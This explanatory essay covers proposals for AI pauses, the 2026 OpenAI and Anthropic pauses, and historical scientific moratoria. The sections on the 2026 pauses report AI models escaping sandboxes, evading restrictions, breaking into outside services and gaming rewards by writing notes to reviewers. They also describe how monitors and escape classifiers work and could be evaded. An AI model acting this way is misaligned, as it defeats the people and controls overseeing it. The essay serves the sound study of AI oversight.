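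The proposal takes advantage of how few companies make the parts. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says inspectors could check that factories make only authorised designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests banning all new AI chips if nobody could monitor production or stop smuggling. The ban would also stop the growth in computing power for customers.

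*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they are one to four years away. Some chips now sold for inference could probably do training without much effort, so designers would have to make new ones deliberately bad at it, and evaders would work hard to get around this. In the meantime, countries would have to track the chips they already have, which *The Closing Window* (2026) considers much harder than tracking new production. Fithian is more optimistic, because a business that buys millions of dollars of equipment has strong tax reasons to report it. He also thinks it would be difficult to cheat on the scale needed to advance the frontier, because that would tie up a huge number of chips for months while the owner pretended to use them for something else.

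A hardwired pause would deal well with compute overhang. AI chips typically last only a few years, so after a decade few chips capable of frontier training would remain. A company that wanted to restart would have to wait for factories to make new ones, and everyone could see the factories doing so. The growth in computing power behind Gan's clock would also stop, at least for training.

Algorithmic overhang would remain, and it matters more over ten years than over two. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two after a decade. That rate would be very unlikely to last if researchers had few chips for experiments. But even if efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the run would need fewer than 2,000 chips, which are far easier to hide than 100,000. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in their op-ed that the length of the pause depends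 on training efficiency and that cheating could become easier to hide as methods improve. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared work. Oversight researchers would need something similar, but the preserves would have to prevent their experiments from improving frontier training.

### Spending the stored chips on oversight

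The computing power that could produce a jump could instead run oversight that would otherwise take too much of a company's computing power. In Gan's plan, a company spends a year learning and then resumes development at the old pace. Capability research would then need fewer chips, freeing one and a half times all the computing power the company had before the pause. After two years, development at the old pace would need only about 3% of the company's chips.

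With so much spare computing power, a company could run several independent monitors on each agent, run more rounds of debate on difficult answers, or test every oversight method on many versions of a model before relying on it. Inference-only chips would suit much of this, because reading another model's output and debating an answer are both inference. But a monitor built permanently into a chip would be hard to update if a new model learned to evade it.

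Chips cannot supply everything that oversight requires. In the earlier example of a thousand debates a day, the judges would still need 250 hours, however many chips the company had. Having another model judge would save those hours, but people would have to trust that model. The company would also have to keep to the old pace of development when its chips would let it go much faster, and a rival coming out of the same pause would have stored chips too.

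## What did AI companies do with their pauses in 2026?

Gan's calculations describe how a company should use a pause. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their own work and published accounts of what they did with the time. These pauses were not coordinated, since no law required them and neither company made its own conditional on the other's, but they are the closest thing to direct evidence of how AI companies use a pause.

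In the table, a long-horizon model is one built to work alone for long periods, and an environment is a set of training tasks and the program that scores a model's attempts.

| Case | What stopped | For how long | What the company did meanwhile | Condition for restarting | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Internal use of one long-horizon model | Not disclosed; over some weeks before 20 July | Built a monitor for whole sequences of actions, and tests based on the failures | A replay of earlier failures with the new safeguards on | OpenAI |
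| OpenAI, July to August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Isolated its research systems and extended monitoring to more work | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool-using work with its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Moved training offline, had agents attack the barriers, fixed the faults | Fixes made; monitoring and shutdown systems improved | OpenAI |
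| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still stopped on 31 August | Built a classifier that blocks escape attempts | Classifier in place; for the rest, manual review or a better classifier | Anthropic, with a METR review of the incidents planned |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Moved staff to safety, fixed security faults, built restricted computing clusters | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic |

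All three of OpenAI's stops have ended, although on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Anthropic had resumed most of its paused training by 31 August, but its pretraining delay was still in effect at the start of December.

### A monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's first pause involved an internal model that could work on one problem for hours or days and had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff who tried the model found it often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had simply stopped. OpenAI then withdrew it from internal use.

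OpenAI's existing controls checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user's permission for sensitive ones. But over several days an agent can take a long series of steps that each look acceptable and together produce something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can halt a session until the user has looked at it. The company also turned the failures into tests. After finding that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, it trained this model to remember them better.

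Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the misses, the model had tried unsuccessfully, and without good reason, to get into other employees' computing resources. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays it ran or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. The model also doesn't do the same thing every time, and OpenAI already knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards. A test on failures the designers hadn't seen would be much better evidence.

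Even so, this is the clearest example from 2026 of a company using a stop to develop a new oversight method. It also supports Belrose's argument, because OpenAI found the problem only because people were using the model, and it concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

### OpenAI's August slowdown

The second stop followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. For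 two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy.

A second reason for caution appeared on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's safety rules, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

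Much of the work that followed was on security. OpenAI separated risky workloads from the internet and from one another, removed shared services that an agent might attack, and reduced the number of accounts with standing privileges. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so for a while oversight researchers had priority over others.

For oversight, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Its monitors had mainly covered internal use of frontier models and the largest training runs, but not all training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI now requires them for all such reinforcement learning and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's actions and any available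 reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. So up to an hour can pass between a warning and a halt, about as long as the long-horizon model once needed to find a way out of its restricted environment.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. This is one of the few published figures for the resources costly oversight requires, and OpenAI adopted the monitoring when no rule required it. The same computing power provides less oversight of a model like Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

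OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after testing the question in retrospect, the company believes the safeguards it was already using in its products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had a method but had not applied it to its own tests, and a longer pause for research would have been the wrong remedy for that failure.

OpenAI restarted the held run on 28 August, once it had put the new safety and security requirements in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. The August hold fit this description, but OpenAI wrote the standards and decided when it had met them, shortly after several of its senior safety staff had left.

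OpenAI continued other work throughout the slowdown, including smaller training runs that were partly for testing its safeguards. The held runs were for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra itself on 3 September, six days after the restart. While the slowdown limited some uses of its chips, OpenAI was arranging to get many more. In a newsletter about the slowdown, it announced that it had joined a project to build about eight gigawatts of data centres in Ohio.

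OpenAI has encouraging evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but we can learn little about the pause from it. In a simulation based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when OpenAI switched its safeguards off, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, most of which must have begun well before August.

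### Eleven days in September

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, OpenAI stopped work again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The August controls were meant to prevent any single compromise from giving a model such access. Either the controls had a gap or the company had not yet applied them everywhere.

This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it built offline environments for training and testing, then had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models escaped from sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted programs), moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training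 after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws they found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, reported some to the makers of the software and resumed training on 1 October.

Using agents as attackers probably saved a lot of time, and it tested the barriers against the kind of system they have to contain. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A route that is harder to exploit may exist, and more capable agents would be better at finding it.

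No outsider confirmed the fixes before training resumed. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July and found several flaws. OpenAI says it has since fixed them in its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups had not verified this.

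OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI resumed training its frontier models three days later. Holding back a release costs revenue and protects the public from that model, but it gives oversight researchers no extra time before the next model.

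### Anthropic cleans up its training

Anthropic made its most thorough changes to training before the incidents that led to its summer pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model, changed the training environments and trained again.

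By spring Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well whatever it is going to do, so reading the reasoning no longer reveals much. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Its staff rebuilt the checking system, and the teams that had made the environments tested and repaired them. Over 10% had problems serious enough for Anthropic to remove them until they were fixed.

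This freeze was a pause only in a loose sense, because training continued. But it is good evidence that a company will give up speed to preserve an oversight method. The new process still depended on human judgement, and some reviewers dismissed the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, but the arrangement is a small example of a resumption condition because the teams' return depended on results rather than a date.

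On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside firm had misconfigured. For most of its tests, the company had been checking only a sample of the records, after the tests ended. It then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It told Axios that the training pauses were to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

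Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person. During training, a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid being caught, so Anthropic modified the training version to remove that incentive. The company has not explained how, and outsiders cannot tell whether the change works.

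Anthropic also studied the causes of such behaviour by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic has released, did nothing as severe. This kind of alignment research helps oversight because companies can use it to decide which parts of training to watch. Anthropic thinks its spring clean-up may have prevented worse incidents. The experiment makes that plausible but doesn't show how much the clean-up helped, because a model trained only on 80 bad environments is exposed to far more cheating than one trained on a normal mixture in which a tenth of the environments are faulty.

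### A pretraining run moved to January

Of the five cases, only Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run did not follow an incident. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

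The work covers both halves of that standard. Mathur reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. It is replacing outside software with its own and improving its training environments and pretraining data. Moving senior people out of the teams that make models more capable is a sacrifice, and probably a better sign of intent than the date of the run.

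Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and be moving to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that staff would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. The METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic are well placed to settle the question, because they might be able to see whether the company had really scheduled the run for November.

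Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had caused "costly delays", but had continued to update its existing top models in recent months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that delay costs a company little, because it covers one day's trading in a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks.

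### How much of this was oversight research?

The first of Amodei's four uses for extra time was repairing operations, and the companies have so far spent most of their pauses on that. They isolated networks, patched software, cut back access to systems and protected model weights from theft. Oversight depends on some of this work, because a monitor is little use if an agent can switch it off or act where it isn't monitored. But none of the work gives people a better way to judge what a model has produced.

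The monitors the companies built supervise models by looking for forbidden behaviour, such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. They would not flag an agent that obeyed every rule but submitted a subtly wrong proof. Neither company's account of its summer pause mentions debate or any other method for checking answers that people cannot assess themselves. Both companies may have been doing such work elsewhere, but it was not the purpose of the pauses.

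The length of the stops probably explains much of this. A company can seal a network or extend an existing monitor in two weeks, but developing a new oversight method takes many rounds of experiment, and a company that expects to resume within weeks has little reason to start. Gan's cheapest plan for staying under his cap involves a stop of seven and a half months. No company has stopped for nearly that long, so the 2026 pauses are poor evidence of how one would use a long pause. They do suggest that companies make their most urgent repairs first, as they presumably would at the start of a longer pause.

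During the stops, the companies also tended to extend methods they already had to more of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic each found that they had monitored some work well and left other work nearly unwatched, and both used the time to close the gap. A pause is supposed to make this kind of adoption easier, and here it happened without any agreement between rivals. In the summer, though, both companies did this only after their models had broken into real organisations' systems. No such attack prompted Anthropic's April measures or its November delay, and OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model because of misbehaviour it had noticed during limited internal use.

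Most of what is known about these pauses comes from the companies that took them. They chose which figures to publish, and none needed outside approval to restart. OpenAI published the details of its September repairs three weeks after training resumed, too late for outsiders to object before the restart. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

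### What the delays are worth in time

A delay gives oversight researchers more time only if it postpones the models they are preparing for. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Research on training methods continues during the delay, so the January run can start with better methods than the November run would have had.

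Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, because releasing a model six weeks late may lose Anthropic customers and prestige while barely delaying the date at which anyone has dangerous AI.

Amodei's other measure is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to build stronger ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that aims to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen the period.

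Lifland's median estimates for these measures are much larger than for the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months.

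A short wait before using each new model can slow research more than a single longer delay because it recurs. If each model makes research 20% faster, a company that waits 14 days to use it does only 1/1.2, or 83%, of the research it could have done in that time, and so loses about 2.3 days. Over six models, it would lose two weeks. If each model made research 50% faster, the company would lose 4.7 days per model. The wait therefore matters most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, which is also when oversight researchers would have the least time.

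These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. He also assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he considers generous. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

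METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI is helping with the work, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve, so it would have to pause half the time to return to its earlier pace. Unlike a delay to one pretraining run, a waiting period at least acts on the cause of the acceleration.

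The waiting period could also help oversight directly. Lotz describes it as covering only research meant to improve capabilities, so Anthropic's safety researchers could use a new model from the first day. Two weeks is long enough to try the previous model's monitors on the new one and have agents run hundreds of small experiments. It is probably too short to replace a monitor that no longer works. The wait has a fixed length, so it would end on schedule even if the replacement weren't ready, unless Anthropic chose to extend it.

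## Did earlier moratoria in science produce lasting safeguards?

The company pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and each bound only the company that declared it. Scientists and governments have kept longer and broader pauses in other fields, and writers on AI often cite three of them: the halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, the freeze on US funding for certain virus research from 2014 to 2017, and the suspension of nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. Those involved hoped to use the time to make the work safer or easier to police.

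### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into the bacterium *E. coli*. Another scientist objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, a newly discovered enzyme had made such combinations much easier.

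In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully about experiments with other animal DNA. The request was voluntary and much narrower than the ban on all recombinant DNA experiments that AI Impacts describes. Nobody could enforce it, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed".

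The halt lasted about seven months, ending in February 1975 at a conference of about 150 scientists at Asilomar, in California. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed history of the conference. Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later in 1975. Three panels were supposed to prepare safety proposals over the winter, but the panel on animal viruses arrived without a draft and wrote one the night before the conference opened. At the meeting, Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted what became the most important new safeguard, biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. One group sketched a safer virus overnight. On the last morning, the scientists voted overwhelmingly for the statement "Work should proceed,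 but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over".

Most of the work on those safeguards came after the pause. An NIH committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules almost immediately and published full guidelines in July 1976. These matched the precautions to the estimated danger and allowed some experiments only in specially weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had stopped his own experiments in 1974, bred such a strain, and the NIH approved it in 1976. Scientists who wanted to do the restricted experiments had a strong reason to develop the safeguard or use one developed by others.

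Federal agencies could also enforce the rules simply, because they paid for most of the research. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients abroad without permission in 1980, the NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

The NIH first substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, then relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. It had good reasons, since scientists had come to think that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. Some safeguards have lasted. Institutions with NIH funding must still review containment before work with recombinant DNA begins, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog.

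Fredrickson argues in a later memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out how dangerous the research was, because they restricted the experiments that could have settled the question. This is close to Belrose's objection to an AI pause. But LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in the memoir's foreword that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the main fault in the guidelines may have been the lack of a clear procedure for changing them.

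### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. The disputed experiments could make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In two studies published in 2012, researchers modified a bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems are similar to people's. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to have such effects on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses.

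During the pause, the government commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and asked an advisory board how to oversee the research. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework, and the NIH lifted the pause that December. Under the framework, a panel would weigh the risks and benefits of any project likely to create or use an enhanced pandemic virus, and judge whether the laboratory could do it safely, before an agency funded it. The government could resume funding once it had a procedure for deciding which experiments to allow, even if scientists had not invented a safer way to run them.

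The panel reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, published by ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness. Two of them had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost funding for their disputed experiments in 2014. The panel approved these two with changes, and funding resumed in 2019, so the pause delayed those researchers by more than four years. The panel rejected the enhanced-virus parts of the other two projects.

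The panel refused half of the four projects it reviewed, which suggests that it took its job seriously. But its recommendations were not binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, and it could review only proposals that the funding agencies referred to it. Agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve such viruses, a phrase that GAO found open to inconsistent interpretation in 2023, as Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* explains. The panel may have seen only four projects because scientists proposed very little research of this kind, or because agencies failed to refer some of it. GAO reports that HHS had not carried out GAO's recommendations by December 2025.

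The review process did not last either. The White House issued a broader policy in 2024, which agencies were due to adopt in May 2025. That month a new president ordered a replacement, and in June the NIH suspended funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. The replacement, dated July 2026, prohibits federal funding for such research. Borderline projects may still qualify after stricter review, including review by an independent body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

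The original dispute also continues. More than eleven years after the pause began, GAO found no broad agreement on how far this research had directly led to vaccines or treatments. This disagreement makes it hard to maintain a stable process for weighing risks against benefits.

### Nuclear tests

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. Fallout from their tests had alarmed people around the world, and the three governments were considering a treaty to ban testing. The main technical difficulty was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect and usually identify explosions of five kilotons (equivalent to 5,000 tonnes of TNT) or more. By early November all three countries had stopped testing while they negotiated in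 Geneva, with no treaty or inspectors, only public statements.

Further research soon made detection look harder. American underground tests just before the halt had produced weaker seismic signals than the experts expected, which raised the five-kiloton limit to about twenty. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Experiments with chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine confirmed that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of a hundred or more, so a fifty-kiloton bomb might look like a half-kiloton one.

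The United States responded in 1959 with Project Vela, a research programme on detection. It paid for a worldwide network of about 120 standardised seismographs and for satellites that could spot explosions in space. But most of the seismographs started working after the moratorium ended, and the first satellites went up in October 1963.

The moratorium hindered this research, because seismologists needed records of underground nuclear explosions and nobody was setting any off. The United States proposed to conduct some for research. Soviet negotiators suspected that it would also learn about weapons from them and wanted to inspect the devices. The two sides never agreed, and no research explosions took place before the moratorium collapsed. An AI pause with an exception for safety experiments could easily lead to a similar dispute.

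The countries could resume nuclear testing without first having a safeguard in place. The United States declared itself free to test from the end of 1959, but it promised to give notice first and held off. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later.

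The three countries signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could already detect most such tests from outside each other's territory. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States had lowered its demand to seven a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty has held among its three original members for more than sixty years, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Better seismology helped governments agree on limits for underground tests, but only a decade or more later.

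### Was the Soviet resumption a stored-up jump?

The Soviet resumption of nuclear testing is the best historical candidate for the overhang that people fear after an AI pause. Official test lists that both governments later published allow a rough check. They show that the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in the last four months of 1961 and 79 in 1962.

| Country | Tests in 1957 | Tests in 1958 | Total, 1959 to 1962 | Expected total at the 1957 rate | Expected total at the 1958 rate |
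|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 138 | 64 | 136 |
| United States | 32 | 77 | 106 | 128 | 308 |

The 1958 rate is probably too high a baseline, because both countries hurried to finish tests before the halt. By either measure, the Soviet Union had made up its missed tests by the end of 1962, and the United States had not. This is partly because the Soviet Union had secretly prepared to resume testing on a date it chose. The United States had let its Pacific testing arrangements lapse and could not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Gan's two-country model has the same weakness, since the side that keeps to the agreement needs time to restart.

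However, the number of tests is a poor measure of capability, and there were political reasons for the surge. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted a show of strength. The most famous test, in October, was of a fifty-megaton bomb that was more than ten times as powerful as any Soviet explosion before the moratorium but never entered service. Physicists drew on years of accumulated knowledge to build it in about four months, after Khrushchev told them in July that testing would resume.

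The comparison with AI holds best for training methods. Soviet and American designers used nuclear tests to learn whether a design worked, and they could keep working on paper during the moratorium. AI researchers could likewise prepare methods during a pause and try them all once it ended. The comparison is weaker for chips, because a large training run produces the more capable system itself, whereas a nuclear test mostly produces information about a weapon that still has to be manufactured. Manufacturing also continued during the moratorium, and the US stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961, to about 22,000 warheads. Companies could similarly keep running more copies of their existing models during a training pause.

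So AI Impacts' conclusion that there are no examples of overhang looks slightly too strong. Its author later examined another candidate, the US navy between the world wars, whose total tonnage seemed to show the pattern. But a naval historian persuaded him not to trust the data, which, according to AI Impacts, seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places.

### How far the precedents carry over

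| Case | Who had to stop | Commercial stakes | How others could notice a breach | Was the safeguard known at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small international community of biologists | Small, but growing | Colleagues, publications and grant reports | Physical containment was; weakened organisms were mostly an idea |
| Gain-of-function | Scientists with US federal grants | Very small | Grant applications and reports | Laboratory containment was; the review process was new |
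| Nuclear tests | Three governments | None, but very large military stakes | Easily above ground, with difficulty for small underground tests | Detection above ground was; reliable detection underground was not |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China | Very large, with military stakes too | Fairly easily for large training runs, with difficulty for small experiments | Security and monitoring partly are; checking work that people cannot judge is not |

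The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging precedent and probably the least similar to AI. The scientists knew one another, published their results and depended on the same few funders, and pausing cost them little money. Even so, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

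Enforcement through grants became less effective as private money came in. Walters reports that US industry's spending on health research rose from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, while federal spending rose from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion. He asks whether a body like the NIH committee can still do its job when industry funds so much of the research. Frontier AI companies get nearly all their money from customers and investors, so the US government could not control them just by threatening to withhold grants. It would need a law, or control over something else they depend on, such as chips.

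The gain-of-function pause shows that one government can act alone when it controls the money, but also that a later administration can easily replace the result. An American AI pause created by executive order could be just as fragile. Nuclear testing is the closest match for the international rivalry over AI, because a few governments each feared that another would gain a decisive advantage. It is also the case in which the voluntary pause failed, and the agreement that lasted covered only what each country could check for itself.

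The last column of the table is the most relevant to oversight. In all three cases, people relied mainly on safeguards that they already understood or could design within a few years. The hardest technical problem, detecting small underground tests, remained unsolved after almost three years without testing, and the 1963 treaty did not ban those tests. An AI pause of similar length would therefore be much more likely to spread known safeguards, such as isolation and monitoring, than to produce a reliable way to check answers nobody understands. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and AI agents may speed up the research in a way that was not possible in 1959. But the seismologists working on test detection at least knew what success would look like, and they had a well-funded programme.

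### Pauses that nobody lifts

If a pause must last until somebody solves a problem that may take decades, it may never end. In the 2023 debate about an AI pause, Matthew Barnett argued that some moratoria end quickly, such as those on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. He thought others had become indefinite bans, including those on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable changes to the human genome. He also cited Germany, which ordered a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 and later phased out its use.

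Two of his examples don't fit well. The United States has now prohibited funding for much of the research covered by its gain-of-function pause. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed instead of turning into a ban, and the countries then ran more tests in 1962 than in any other year. Still, he is right on his main point, that the people who start a pause may not control when it ends.

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He expected a temporary pause to be extended by default. Many people who worry about AI think it might hide its intentions, and he knew of no method that could prove that an AI was not doing so. He doubted that companies could supply such proof within decades if governments demanded it. Fear of a sudden jump in capability would also make governments increasingly reluctant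 to lift the pause as it went on.

Barnett considered a lasting ban substantially worse than a short pause, largely because of what enforcing it would require. The price of computing has halved about every two or three years since 1945. If an international ban on producing hardware made computing eleven times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Many more people could then afford to train advanced AI, and better training methods would let them do so sooner. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. A lasting ban would also delay the benefits of AI for people alive today.

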